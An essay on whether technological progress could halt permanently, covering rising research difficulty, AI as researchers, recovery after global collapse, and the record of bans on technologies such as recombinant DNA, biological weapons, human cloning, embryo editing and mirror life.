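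The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in *Scientific Progress* (1978) that each new level of discovery needs more powerful and more expensive equipment than the last. He concluded that if spending stopped growing, important results would come more and more slowly but never stop altogether. Jones's equation gives a similar result for a constant population.

Fundamental physics may already be an example. Branahl (2024), in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, argues that parts of the field have stalled because physicists cannot do the experiments that would test their theories, although their methods are sound. He calls such programmes stagnant to distinguish them from failing ones, and he recommends patience because the experiments may one day become possible. The stall would then have been only a delay, but nobody can tell during a stall how long it will last.

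Any argument that development will stop because it becomes too difficult has to address Bostrom's point that if every step is feasible, completing them all only takes time. He also considers complexity barriers, where each attempt to make a system safer or more capable adds parts that can fail in new ways. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued this about industrial accidents, and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued something similar about software. Bostrom answers that such a barrier would have to block every route to a radically different human condition, including biotechnology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence, which he thinks is unlikely.

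His point about separate routes is persuasive, but his point about feasible steps holds only if the steps don't get harder too quickly. Suppose the first step takes ten years and each later one takes twice as long as the one before. Each step is feasible on its own, but the thirtieth would take more than five billion years. Humanity could finish such a series in the available time only if the workforce also grew, or if progress elsewhere made the later steps easier. Progress elsewhere has often helped with particular technologies, but for the economy as a whole, the estimates of β suggest that difficulty has grown faster than tools have improved. However, those estimates come from less than a century of data, during which US productivity rose roughly fourfold, so they are weak evidence about what would happen over a thousandfold improvement.

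### What a silent galaxy can tell us

If technology usually levels off early, this might explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* proposes that the galaxy contains a modest number of civilisations, all of which have reached a plateau somewhat above our level and made no further leap comparable to harnessing electricity. They could not build structures around stars or run powerful beacons for millions of years, so we would see no sign of them. Detecting such a structure or beacon would refute the idea.

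Astronomers' failure to find other civilisations is very weak evidence for a plateau. It fits equally well with a galaxy in which we are alone, civilisations destroy themselves, or civilisations are common but quiet and we have hardly started looking. The paper rules out the first possibility by assuming that humanity is not special. Its figure of about 100,000 civilisations is the midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, between a single civilisation and ten billion, a choice it acknowledges is somewhat arbitrary. The paper says its weakest assumption may be that every civilisation refrains from sending out self-replicating probes. It suggests that they would fear losing control of the probes and get bored with finding others at the same level.

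The proposal gives even less support to the idea that civilisations run out of researchers. Even if each of 100,000 independent civilisations had only a 0.0007% chance of escaping the plateau, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one did. Falling birth rates or a loss of interest in science could hardly stop species with different biology and politics that reliably. A limit set by physics could, since it would be the same for everyone, but a civilisation that stopped at that limit would have reached technological maturity.

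### Machines as researchers

Jones names artificial intelligence as one development that could keep living standards rising while the population falls. AI systems already do parts of research under human direction. Whether they can remove the limit that population places on research depends mainly on whether research would still need people, not only on how clever or numerous the systems are.

Suppose that each human researcher can direct a fixed number of machines and the machines cannot work without direction. The research workforce then shrinks as fast as the population does. Machines that multiplied everyone's research effort by ten would raise the ceiling from 1.6 to 3.1 times today's technology, as would a tenfold increase in human researchers. If they multiplied it by a thousand, progress would still stop, at about 14 times today's technology.

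If machines and people can partly substitute for each other in research, the number of machines has to grow fast enough to offset the decline in people. Suppose research effort is the square root of the product of the number of people and the number of machines. If the population shrinks by 1% a year, effort holds steady when the number of machines grows by 1% a year, and the ceiling disappears. If the machines' share in research is only a tenth instead of a half, their number has to grow by 9% a year forever.

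The limit disappears most clearly if machines can do every task, including work outside the laboratory such as mining metals, making chips, running power stations and repairing equipment. If any of these tasks still requires people, a shrinking population limits the number of machines. Once machines can maintain and replace themselves, even a constant number of them is enough for technology to advance without limit, and development could continue after the last people had died.

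A constant number of machine researchers would still find new ideas harder and harder to reach. With β at 3, the research workforce has to grow eightfold each time technology doubles, or progress slows. Better technology might supply the extra researchers by making machines cheaper to build and run. Progress speeds up if a doubling of technology leads to more than eight times as many machine researchers. If it leads to fewer, progress slows unless someone invests in building the rest. Fields where ideas get harder to find more slowly need much less growth in researchers. With β at 0.2, as in chips, 15% more per doubling would be enough. Machines could therefore drive rapid progress in computing for some time while medicine and agriculture still moved slowly.

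A few million people with self-maintaining machine researchers could do more research than eight billion people without them. If such machines existed, a small population would not be enough to stop development permanently. Something would have to destroy the machines and the means of rebuilding them, or somebody would have to keep them switched off.

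## Catastrophe and the failure to recover

A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could wreck factories and laboratories worldwide and kill most of the people who know how to run them, and research would then stop almost at once. But Bostrom expects that humanity would eventually rebuild even after a complete collapse, so he thinks anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain why the survivors' descendants would never rebuild. He finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that humanity survives but can never reverse.

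To get back to present technology, enough people would have to survive, feed themselves, keep or relearn useful knowledge, find tools and materials, find energy, rebuild industry and resume scientific research. Survivors could keep trying for thousands of years after a failed attempt, so recovery would fail permanently only if every attempt in every region failed until humanity died out. Multiplying the probabilities of the seven steps, which gives a 48% chance of recovery if each is 90%, leaves out these later attempts.

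### What past collapses can tell us

Between about 1200 and 1150 BC, the Hittite empire and the palace states of Mycenaean Greece fell, and Egypt and Assyria lost much of their power. Historians still argue about the causes of this Late Bronze Age collapse. The Greeks stopped writing for about four centuries, then adapted an alphabet from the Phoenicians, who had kept writing. If every literate society had fallen at the same time, the Greeks would have had no one to borrow a writing system from.

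Other famous recoveries are also hard to generalise from because they had outside help. A Happier World, a video series that summarises MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, describes how Hiroshima had water pumps and a limited rail service running within days of the atomic bombing, and regained its earlier population within a decade. But the rest of Japan could send food, engineers and new residents, and no outside region could do that after a worldwide collapse.

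The Black Death comes closer to a test because it struck a whole continent. It killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans, and perhaps a tenth of humanity. Europe's population took about two centuries to recover, but technology and the economy suffered little. Some historians think the shortage of workers even encouraged labour-saving inventions, although the economic historian Gregory Clark found that the gains in income disappeared within a century. But the plague left buildings, tools and books intact, and most people lived on food from nearby fields. A modern city that lost half its people might also lose its power supply and food deliveries. No event in recorded history has killed more than about 20% of the world's population, so there is no precedent for the deadlier catastrophes that worry people most.

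Prehistory offers more cases, though the evidence is less direct. Riris and colleagues (2024) combined radiocarbon dates from 16 earlier studies to estimate how populations rose and fell over the past 30,000 years. *How long until recovery after collapse?* (2024), Florian Jehn's review of this research for Existential Crunch, reports that most downturns lasted between 100 and 500 years and the longest about 2,000. Populations that had suffered more downturns recovered faster, but Jehn notes that modern civilisation has had very little experience of them.

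Perhaps the best historical evidence for recovery comes from the origins of civilisation rather than from collapses. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Precipice* (2020) that isolated peoples have founded civilisations independently at least seven times. None of them had an advanced neighbour to copy or the ruins of an earlier industrial society to search. But they all had the mild and stable climate of the past 11,700 years, and none industrialised without contact with the others.

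### Survivors and their food

If a catastrophe killed 99% of people, about 80 million would be left, roughly as many as lived in 2500 BC. If it killed 99.99%, 800,000 would be left. These survivors might live in thousands of small, isolated groups, and a group of a hundred people can't spare many to be blacksmiths or doctors. But a population of 800,000 that grew by 1% a year would reach 80 million in about 460 years. A small population could therefore delay recovery for a long time, but it would prevent recovery only if something kept births from exceeding deaths.

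The first years would probably be the most dangerous, since soot from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests. Survivors would then need to farm again. Luisa Rodriguez examined the later stages of recovery in a draft she wrote in 2019 and 2020 and published more than two years afterwards, warning that parts of it were probably substantially wrong. She draws on *The Knowledge*, the astrobiologist Lewis Dartnell's guide to rebuilding civilisation. Survivors could take seeds from seed vaults and fertilise their fields with manure for nitrogen, wood ash for potassium and crushed bones for phosphorus. With crop rotation and fairly simple tools, one farm worker could support five other people, about as many as in Britain after its agricultural revolution.

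If people forgot how to do this, they might get stuck. Farmers who grow barely enough to live on could starve if an untested method failed, so they avoid new methods. Yields then stay low and the population stays small, and a small population has few new ideas. Rodriguez thinks such a trap would probably be temporary. People in several regions started farming independently within a few thousand years of each other, once the climate had stabilized after the last glacial period.

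The same evidence suggests that a change in climate could block recovery for far longer. If farming began only when the climate allowed it, a sufficiently different climate might rule it out. Rodriguez says she now considers lasting stagnation more likely than she did when she wrote the draft, mainly because temperatures might take hundreds of thousands of years to return to present levels after extreme warming.

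Even that would be a delay, but humanity could die out before such a long delay ended. Suppose that farming was impossible for 200,000 years. If natural disasters had a one in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year, humanity would have about a 79% chance of surviving until farming became possible again. If the yearly risk were one in 87,000, the chance of surviving that long would be only about 10%.

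It is uncertain how much warming would make farming impossible everywhere. MacAskill claims that even 15°C of warming would not exceed the lethal limits for crops in most regions, though some climate scientists dispute this. Survivors could also move towards the poles, so warming would have to make the cooler regions unsuitable too, or make the weather too erratic for people to rely on a harvest. Climate is still the most convincing candidate for blocking recovery for a very long time, because it could affect every group of survivors at once and they could do nothing to change it.

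### What survivors would still know

The world has about 2.6 million libraries, of which about 700,000 are in countries that neither have nuclear weapons nor belong to a nuclear alliance. About 80,000 are in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war, and paper can last for centuries in a dry climate. Rodriguez concludes that at least some survivors could relearn germ theory, crop rotation and basic physics and chemistry from books.

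Books would help most if people started using them soon after the catastrophe. In Rodriguez's more pessimistic estimates, recovery takes many thousands of years, and by then nearly all the paper would have rotted. People might also no longer know the language the books were written in. Communities that kept teaching their children to read and copied the most useful books could avoid both problems, which makes the first few generations especially important.

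Durable objects preserve skills less reliably. Europeans largely lost the ability to make structural concrete after the fall of Rome and did not fully regain it until the nineteenth century, although the Pantheon stood the whole time. People could see from the Pantheon that such a dome was possible, but not what the concrete was made of. Alexander Rose of the Long Now Foundation, quoted in the foundation's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch*, adds that an aqueduct is worthless without a society to maintain it.

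People can also lose skills that matter a great deal to them. In 1912 the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers reported that the inhabitants of the Torres Islands, in what is now Vanuatu, no longer knew how to build seagoing canoes. A better-known case is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, it had perhaps 4,000 inhabitants, who made far fewer kinds of tool than people on the mainland. Earlier Tasmanians had made bone tools and eaten a lot of fish, but both practices died out more than 3,000 years ago.

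In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed that the population was too small to keep its more difficult skills. In his model, everyone in each generation tries to copy the most skilled person. Most do worse, but a few do better through luck or talent, and a larger population is more likely to include someone who does. Average skill changes in each generation by

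−α + β(0.58 + ln N)

Skill improves only if the number of learners, N, is greater than e^(α/β − 0.58), where α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original and β is how much the copies vary. About 600 learners are enough for a skill where α is seven times β, but a harder skill, where α is nine times β, takes about 4,500. A population of 4,000 could therefore keep improving the easier skill while gradually losing the harder one.

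In the model, isolation would do more damage than the deaths. Eight billion people who could all learn from each other could sustain a skill with α up to 23.4 times β. For 80 million people the limit would be 18.8, but it would fall to 7.5 if they lived in isolated groups of a thousand. This problem too would shrink as the groups grew and began to trade.

Several anthropologists reject Henrich's explanation of the Tasmanian case. Dwight Read argued that the Tasmanians had adequate tools for their conditions, and that hunter-gatherers make more elaborate tools where food is less reliable, not where there are more people. Others suggest that the Tasmanians gave up fish because seals and other game provided more fat. Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016) objected that people in small societies mostly learn from their parents and other relatives, not from the best practitioner in the population.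 In Henrich's favour, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) found that larger island populations in Oceania had more kinds of fishing tool and more complex ones. Even if Henrich is right about Tasmania, his argument applies less to written knowledge, which doesn't degrade each time someone learns from it. However, much of what surgeons and machinists know has never been written down.

### Materials and fuel

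Survivors would find many materials more easily than their ancestors did. Ord notes that it is much easier to reforge iron from old railings than to smelt it from ore. Leftover tools could also save a lot of time. It took 200 to 300 years of gradual improvement to make the first precise metal screw, but anyone who salvages one can use it to cut many more. In the 1980s one machinist built a metalworking shop starting with just clay, sand, charcoal and scrap metal.

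Some materials would be harder to get. Sulphuric acid, which is used in fertiliser, batteries and explosives, is made from sulphur, and miners have already taken most of the sulphur from easily reached volcanic deposits. Survivors would have to extract it from pyrite instead, which takes more chemistry. Natural rubber comes from a few places in the tropics, so most groups couldn't get it until long-distance trade resumed. Both shortages would only delay survivors, since the materials would still exist.

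A lack of easily mined coal is a more serious worry. Early steam engines turned only about 1% of the energy in their fuel into useful work. Mine owners bought them anyway to pump water out of coal mines, where fuel cost very little. Dartnell (2015), in *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?*, asks whether anybody would have had the chance to try out and improve such inefficient machines without easily mined coal. He also doubts that people could build an internal combustion engine without first learning on simpler steam engines. According to MacAskill, Dartnell concludes that industrialising again without fossil fuels would be difficult.

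Plenty of coal is still accessible. In 2018 a single surface mine in Wyoming produced about 100 million tons, twice as much as Great Britain produced in 1850. Ord thinks that survivors could get coal from abandoned mines and reserves more easily than eighteenth-century miners could. MacAskill worries that people could use up the accessible coal if they keep burning it. A Happier World reports his view that 80 million survivors would find it extremely hard to industrialise without it, which he considers a further reason to stop using coal now. The two views are compatible, because Ord is describing the coal that remains today and MacAskill is describing a later collapse, when that coal may be gone. Burning most of the world's coal would cause a great deal of warming, so survivors with the least coal would also face some of the worst conditions for farming.

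Without coal, intense heat would be the hardest thing to replace. Dartnell explains that concentrated sunlight can raise steam but has difficulty reaching the temperatures inside a blast furnace. Do the Math's *Shedding our Fossil Fuel Suit* points out that an electric heater hot enough to melt metal may damage itself, whereas fuel is meant to be used up. Arc furnaces do melt steel with electricity, but survivors would first need a large power supply. Charcoal is the simplest alternative. It burns hotter than coal, and people can keep making it as long as they replant the trees. Brazilian companies still use it to smelt several million tonnes of iron a year.

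Charcoal requires a lot of land. The historian E. A. Wrigley estimated that replacing the coal England and Wales burned in 1850 would have taken about 48 million acres of woodland, roughly 30% more than their entire area. But that is only about 0.5% of the world's forests. A thinly populated world would have enough wood to support an industrial economy the size of Victorian Britain's, though not one the size of today's, and people would have to build it near forests and rivers.

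Water and wind could supply much of the rest. Advanced Science News' *Would a fossil fuel free industrial revolution have been possible* notes that people were generating electricity with waterwheels and windmills and driving battery-powered carriages by the late nineteenth century. Researchers who fitted a generator to a traditional windmill got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year from it, compared with the 40,000 that an average European uses across all forms of energy. However, nineteenth-century inventors worked in economies that already ran largely on coal. Nobody has shown that a society could get that far without coal, though no step is known to require it. The loss of coal is therefore a good reason to expect a slower recovery, but only weak evidence that a society would never recover.

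### A second industrial revolution

Farming began independently in several places, but the Industrial Revolution happened only once. This might mean that it needed a rare combination of circumstances, such as Britain's cheap coal, high wages, colonial trade and enthusiasm for experiment. It might also mean very little, since British methods spread so fast that nobody else had time to industrialise independently. China under the Song dynasty, between the tenth and thirteenth centuries, had blast furnaces, movable type and water-powered textile machinery, and some historians think it came close to an industrial revolution. Some say the same of Rome.

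Rodriguez deals with this uncertainty by imagining that history ran many times. Her best guess is that an industrial revolution would follow the start of farming after 10,000 years on average, with a 90% range of 500 to 30,000 years. If only one history in ten would have industrialised as soon as Britain did, the average rises to about 90,000 years. She then estimates how much faster or slower the process would be the second time.

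| What would differ from the first time | Effect on the speed of recovery |
|---|---|
| Fewer natural resources, but more leftover goods | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Books and other surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Dislike of technology | 0.9 to 1 times |
| All of these multiplied together | 2.7 to 90 times |

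Dividing by the total speed-up gives a recovery time of 100 to 3,700 years on her best guess and 1,000 to 33,000 years on the pessimistic one. Most of the speed-up comes from institutions and values, such as property rights and the scientific method, and she calls that estimate very speculative. Without their contribution, the total would be between 0.5 and 9 times, so recovery might be slower than the original development. The best guess would then become roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years.

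Jehn estimates that recovering from hunting and gathering to an industrial society would take about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. He allows about 2,000 years to establish farming, 2,500 to reach a complex pre-industrial society and 500 to industrialise. The 2,500-year figure comes from a study by Wand and Hoyer (2024), who traced the growth of social complexity in 23 historical series from different regions. These figures measure how long the transitions took where they happened, not how likely they were. Modern humans lived without farming for most of their roughly 200,000 years. Jehn thinks a return to pre-industrial society is fairly likely if the environment is still suitable, but he is unsure whether people would industrialise again.

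Rodriguez estimates the probability of recovery by comparing recovery times with the risk that natural disasters wipe out humanity first. If recovery takes T years on average, and so occurs at a rate of 1/T per year, and the yearly chance of extinction is x, then the probability that recovery comes first is 1/(1 + xT).

| Average recovery time | Extinction chance of 1 in 870,000 a year | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
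|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 99.9% | 99% | 93% |
| 30,000 years | 97% | 74% | 32% |
| 90,000 years | 91% | 49% | 13% |

Rodriguez's main result, a 97% to 99.99% chance of recovery, uses the lowest of these extinction rates. Her harsher assumptions give 32% to 93%. All three rates come from Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), who estimated upper limits on natural extinction risk from how long humans have survived. They found that the yearly risk is almost certainly below one in 14,000 and probably below one in 870,000, so the right-hand column is very pessimistic. Because humans were few and had simple tools for most of that time, the limits should apply reasonably well to a world after a collapse.

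A more serious problem is that only natural extinction can prevent recovery in this calculation. The result of 97% or more is the chance that recovery comes in time, assuming it is possible. If there is a 5% chance that extreme heat or some unknown obstacle would make recovery impossible, the overall chance can't be above 95%, however low the extinction rate. Rodriguez lists several such possible obstacles, including critical skills that nobody can learn from books and unforeseen shortages.

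### Would survivors want to rebuild?

People who had lived through a catastrophe caused by technology might not want the technology back. Rodriguez thinks this would slow recovery by 10% at most. A lasting halt would require every group of survivors to keep refusing the technology, and forcing them all to comply would take the surveillance and military power that the collapse had destroyed. With so many independent groups, the restart rate would probably be too high to sustain one.

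Science might return more slowly than industry, because craftsmen can improve engines for a long time without understanding them. But a society that already had engines, printing and surviving textbooks would have the means and a strong motive to do research. It is hard to see what would permanently prevent this research, unless someone gained enough power to forbid it.

Haydn Belfield wrote the chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse* (2023), a collection of essays on historical and future collapses. In a comment on the summary by A Happier World, he said the chapter's main conclusion is that a collapse from which humanity never recovers is unlikely but cannot be ruled out. He considers it more important to ask which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world, since they could be much worse for future progress than today's. On this view, a collapse could lead to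 permanent stagnation indirectly, if survivors rebuilt an industrial civilisation under rulers who then deliberately stopped development and had the technology to enforce their decision.

### Collapse again and again

A recovered civilisation could also collapse again. Bostrom argues that this cycle could continue indefinitely only if its cause were strong enough to bring down civilisation everywhere but too weak to kill everyone. The cause would also have to recur every time people rebuilt, even though each civilisation starts from different conditions and may learn from the last one's mistakes.

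Nuclear war might meet the first two conditions, but probably not the third. Any civilisation that learns enough physics can work out how to build a bomb. But one successor might have a single government by then, or its leaders might take the radioactive ruins as a warning, and only one civilisation would have to avoid nuclear war to break the pattern. Environmental damage may fail the third condition for a similar reason. The geographer Jared Diamond blames it for many past collapses, and says one reason they happened is that people didn't notice slow changes until it was too late. A later civilisation could keep better records and notice them in time.

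A cause that came with advanced civilisation would be more likely to recur. The archaeologist Joseph Tainter argued that societies solve their problems by adding officials, infrastructure and armies, until these cost more than they bring in and the society collapses. Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, suggests that a certain type of complexity makes modern societies fragile and could lead to a catastrophe without any single dangerous invention. But collapse would recur endlessly only if every route to maturity required that type of complexity. A society that paid more for spare capacity and local supplies might avoid it. Universe Today's *Which Types of Civilizations Collapse and Which Can Endure?* reports research in which some types of civilisation appear doomed, depending on how they govern themselves, use resources and recover from collapse. But if other types can last, the cycle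 will end once survivors happen to build one.

Suppose that each cycle has a 10% chance of ending in technological maturity, a 5% chance of ending in extinction and an 85% chance of leading to another cycle. After ten cycles, about 20% of possible histories would still be cycling. Two thirds of all histories would eventually reach maturity, since maturity is twice as likely as extinction in every cycle. If a cycle took 5,000 years, civilisation would have almost no chance of still cycling after a million years. For a two in three chance of cycling that long, the combined chance of maturity or extinction would have to be about 0.2% per cycle. Bostrom says that endless cycling would require a "carefully calibrated homeostatic mechanism", like a thermostat, to keep civilisation within a narrow range.

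The odds of reaching maturity could also fall with each cycle. Rodriguez thinks there are enough natural resources to rebuild once or even a few times, but is much less sure about many times. The essay *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* also explores the worry that each civilisation uses up resources its successors would need. Suppose that the chance of reaching maturity starts at 10% and halves with every cycle, while the chance of extinction stays at 5%. Only about 18% of histories would then ever reach maturity, compared with 67% if the odds stayed the same. Nearly all the rest would keep collapsing and rebuilding until they ended in extinction. The halving is only an assumption, and it may be too pessimistic. Although coal can't be reused once burnt, people can recycle steel many times, and each civilisation leaves more ruins and books that its successors can use.

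## Bans on single technologies and how long they have held

Nobody has ever tried to stop all research, so the best evidence about deliberate halts comes from bans on single technologies. These are much easier to arrange than a general halt, because people give up only one technology and carry on with the rest. If even these bans tend to fail within decades, people are very unlikely to keep up a general halt for thousands of years.

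### Surveys of abandoned technologies

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, collects cases of what he calls technological restraint, meaning a decision to hold off indefinitely from developing a technology, or at least from deploying it. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he points out that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons. The physicist Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but nobody built it. States also abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered. Maas has a longer list of about 160 candidate cases, though many still need analysis.

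Katja Grace, co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, made a similar list in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She chose technologies she guessed were valuable and that people seemed to have slowed drastically out of concern for safety or ethics. For example, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year.

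AI Impacts uses a stricter test. In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, researchers look for cases where somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because it would harm others. They find candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching related writing, then investigate the promising ones. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases they investigated (geoengineering, nuclear power, and vaccine trials in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers) and eleven plausible cases they had not.

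These lists can't be used to estimate how often restraint succeeds. They were compiled to find out whether people could restrain AI, so they collect successes and leave out the failures needed for comparison. Maas argues that people usually underestimate how often restraint works, because they remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop and mostly forget the ones that were never built. When historians do notice an unbuilt weapon, they may assume that the government gave it up only because it would never have worked.

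Maas is probably right that many cases are missing. But many of the missing technologies may have been bad investments that would have been dropped without any resistance. He finds that people often stopped because they thought a technology would fail, cost too much or duplicate something they already had. In other cases the cause was political infighting or instability. He finds genuine concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public pressure in only "a few cases". Some of his explanations are also open to doubt. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to the more masculine image of petrol cars, but the poor range of early batteries would explain it at least as well.

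A very valuable technology may tempt hardly anyone if its developers can't capture the value. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, geoengineering could provide benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by limiting global warming, at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. But no company could charge the whole world for a cooler climate. AI Impacts considers this uncertainty about who would capture the value the biggest reason to doubt that its cases are examples of people resisting strong temptations.

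Geoengineering also shows how suddenly restraint can end. Scientists had proposed it by 1974, but a taboo on researching it held until the editor of a major climate journal broke it in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers on the subject had grown more than 20-fold. Even so, opponents have blocked most outdoor experiments.

The abandoned nuclear weapons programmes are limited evidence for a different reason. Most of the states that considered building the bomb gave up, but ten built it. Preventing a capability requires everyone to refrain from developing it, so a high proportion of abandoned programmes is not enough.

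### Five bans compared

Five biological cases show more clearly what happens when people try to stop a line of research. In four of them, people tried to act before a dangerous or objectionable capability arrived. The fifth, the Biological Weapons Convention, came after several states had built such weapons, but it is the oldest of these bans still in force and the clearest example of secret cheating.

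| Ban | What it was meant to stop | Who could gain from a breach | How visible a breach would be | How long it held | What ended or weakened it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974–75 | Certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms | Scientists competing for discoveries and patents | Fairly visible in a small field | Seven months, with no known breach | Scientists replaced it with safety guidelines, which they later relaxed |
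| Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975 | Development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons | States that wanted a secret weapon | Hard to see without inspections | 51 years as a treaty, but the Soviet Union broke it from the start | Secret programmes and the lack of verification |
| Bans on human reproductive cloning, from 1997 | The birth of a cloned child | A few would-be parents, and doctors seeking fame | Easy to hide unless somebody announced it | About 29 years, with no confirmed breach | Nothing so far, though animal cloning has improved |
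| Restraint on heritable genome editing, from 2015 | Pregnancies with edited embryos | Scientists seeking fame, some parents, and companies | Easy to hide unless somebody announced it | About three and a half years until the first births | One scientist's breach, and later commercial interest |
| Call not to create mirror life, 2024 | A living organism made of mirror-image molecules | Scientists, and possibly states or companies | Probably visible while it needs a large project | Nearly two years, during which nobody could have broken it | Nothing so far, though related research continues |

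### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford planned to put genes from a tumour virus into a common gut bacterium. Another scientist objected that the bacterium might spread cancer, and Berg dropped the experiment. New methods soon made such work much easier. In July 1974, a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off certain kinds of experiment until a conference could assess the danger. The conference took place at Asilomar, California, in February 1975.

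Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015) reports that everyone observed the moratorium, although no authority enforced it and some scientists disagreed with it. The field was small, and many of its best-known members had signed the call for it. Scientists also had selfish reasons to cooperate. Many feared that the government would regulate them if they did not regulate themselves, and a law professor's talk on legal liability alarmed the attendees.

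It must also have helped that the scientists expected to resume soon. They lifted the moratorium after seven months and adopted guidelines that allowed most experiments to go ahead with precautions. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made compliance a condition of its funding, and companies complied voluntarily. A European committee advised on the rules until 1980, as *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes.

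The guidelines ruled out a few experiments altogether. But Grace doubts that this is much evidence about whether the same scientists would have given up the whole field for good if the danger had looked worse, because that would have been a far greater sacrifice. Many participants wanted to get back to work, some thought that nobody should ever constrain science, and several admitted that researchers tended to see danger in other people's experiments but not in their own.

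Commercial interest grew even during the moratorium. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, according to the historian Doogab Yi's *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025). In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the rat insulin gene, broke the NIH guidelines by using material that the NIH had not yet certified. They kept working with the results for a time after discovering the mistake, and the university investigated only after rumours spread.

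The new company Genentech avoided such trouble by building an artificial insulin gene, which the guidelines did not restrict. Its scientists and their partners used the gene to produce human insulin in 1978, and late that year the NIH began to relax its rules. The restrictions had changed how scientists produced human insulin but had not stopped anyone from producing it. Berg also thinks the prospect of commercial products made people lose interest in banning the research.

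Loosening the restrictions was right if the danger was as small as most biologists now believe. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, consider the fears of 1975 greatly overstated and credit the research with insulin, vaccines and pest-resistant crops. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists can pause research for a few months, but it doesn't help much in judging whether they could permanently give up something useful.

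### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention is the only one of the five bans that its makers explicitly intended to be permanent. Its text sets no end date, although a state can withdraw with three months' notice. Imperiale and Casadevall count 188 parties to the treaty and only five states that have neither signed nor ratified it. The treaty has no verification provisions, partly because biological weapons programmes are harder to identify than nuclear ones.

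The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and was one of the three states that kept its official records. Within two years it was expanding its weapons programme behind a nominally civilian organisation, Biopreparat, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a weapons programme but had little inside evidence until a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

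Imperiale and Casadevall point out that there is no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological agent in the treaty's first 50 years, and they see this as evidence that the treaty has kept people safe. The treaty may have helped to discourage the use of biological weapons, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from developing them. A ban on research can therefore fail completely in one country even if no one ever uses the resulting weapons.

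It is also unclear how much the treaty's other members gave up. The United States had ended its offensive programme in 1969, before the treaty existed, and had nuclear weapons to deter attacks. Biological weapons act slowly and might infect the attacker's own population. Grace lists them as a possible example of restraint, but adds that they may just not be useful.

### Cloned and edited children

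Many governments outlawed human cloning after Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. In 2005 a divided UN General Assembly called for a worldwide ban in a non-binding declaration. A company linked to a religious sect claimed in 2002 to have cloned a baby, but it never produced evidence. Nobody has yet shown that a human clone exists, although Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018 by a method similar to the one used for Dolly.

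Grace considers human cloning and genetic modification notable because countries have barely pursued them, even though she thinks they would make a country more competitive and there is no explicit agreement among countries to avoid them. But any advantage from cloning would take decades to arrive, and a scientist's clone might not want to be a scientist. Most infertile couples can use fertility treatment or donated eggs or sperm instead. Cloned animals also often die before or soon after birth, so a doctor who tried to clone people could expect to cause babies' deaths and go to prison. If hardly anyone wants to clone a person, that would explain why no one has in almost 30 years.

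Scientists' efforts to restrain heritable genome editing, which makes genetic changes that descendants can inherit, began much like Asilomar. According to *Trust in Science*, a 2017 article, scientists first discussed the matter informally, then called in a journal for a ban on certain uses, and then held a larger conference. That conference, in December 2015, concluded that it would be irresponsible to proceed until researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed.

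In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to try to protect them from HIV. Several foreign scientists had known about his plans, but none had warned the public. Most of the world learned of the breach only because he wanted credit for it. A third child was born from his project, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. No other researcher is known to have repeated the experiment since.

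One could say that this ban failed within four years or that it survived its first serious challenge. It protected children fairly well afterwards, because his punishment probably discouraged imitators. It did not prevent the capability from being developed, though the technique was crude and the girls did not get quite the changes he intended. Demand may be growing. In 2025, American start-ups were raising money to develop embryo editing, while several gene-therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium.

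### Mirror life

Many molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Living things nearly always use the same form of each. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms, so immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise it. In December 2024, a group of scientists argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should create one, and published a 299-page report on the risks.

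The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that several of these scientists had previously regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal. They estimated that the capability was at least a decade away and would need large investments. Glickstein's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) puts it 10 to 30 years away.

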